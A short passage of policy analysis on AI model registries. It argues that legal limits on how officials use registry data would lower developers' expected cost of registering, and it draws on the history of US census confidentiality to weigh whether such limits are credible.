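Limits on how officials use registry data would most directly address the developer's fear of pressure. A law could let officials use the names and contacts in a register to enforce registration and respond to incidents, but forbid them to use them in trade talks or when awarding government contracts. If this reduced the chance of the $100 million order from 20 to 2 percent, the developer's expected cost of registering would fall from $22 million to $4 million, and it would again choose to register.

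The developer has to believe that the limits will last. American census records are confidential by law, but Congress weakened that protection during the Second World War. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Today a census employee who reveals someone's answers can go to prison for up to five years. A similar penalty for misusing an AI register would make the limits more believable, although a later Congress could repeal it. A registrar can give more lasting protection by never collecting information it doesn't need.
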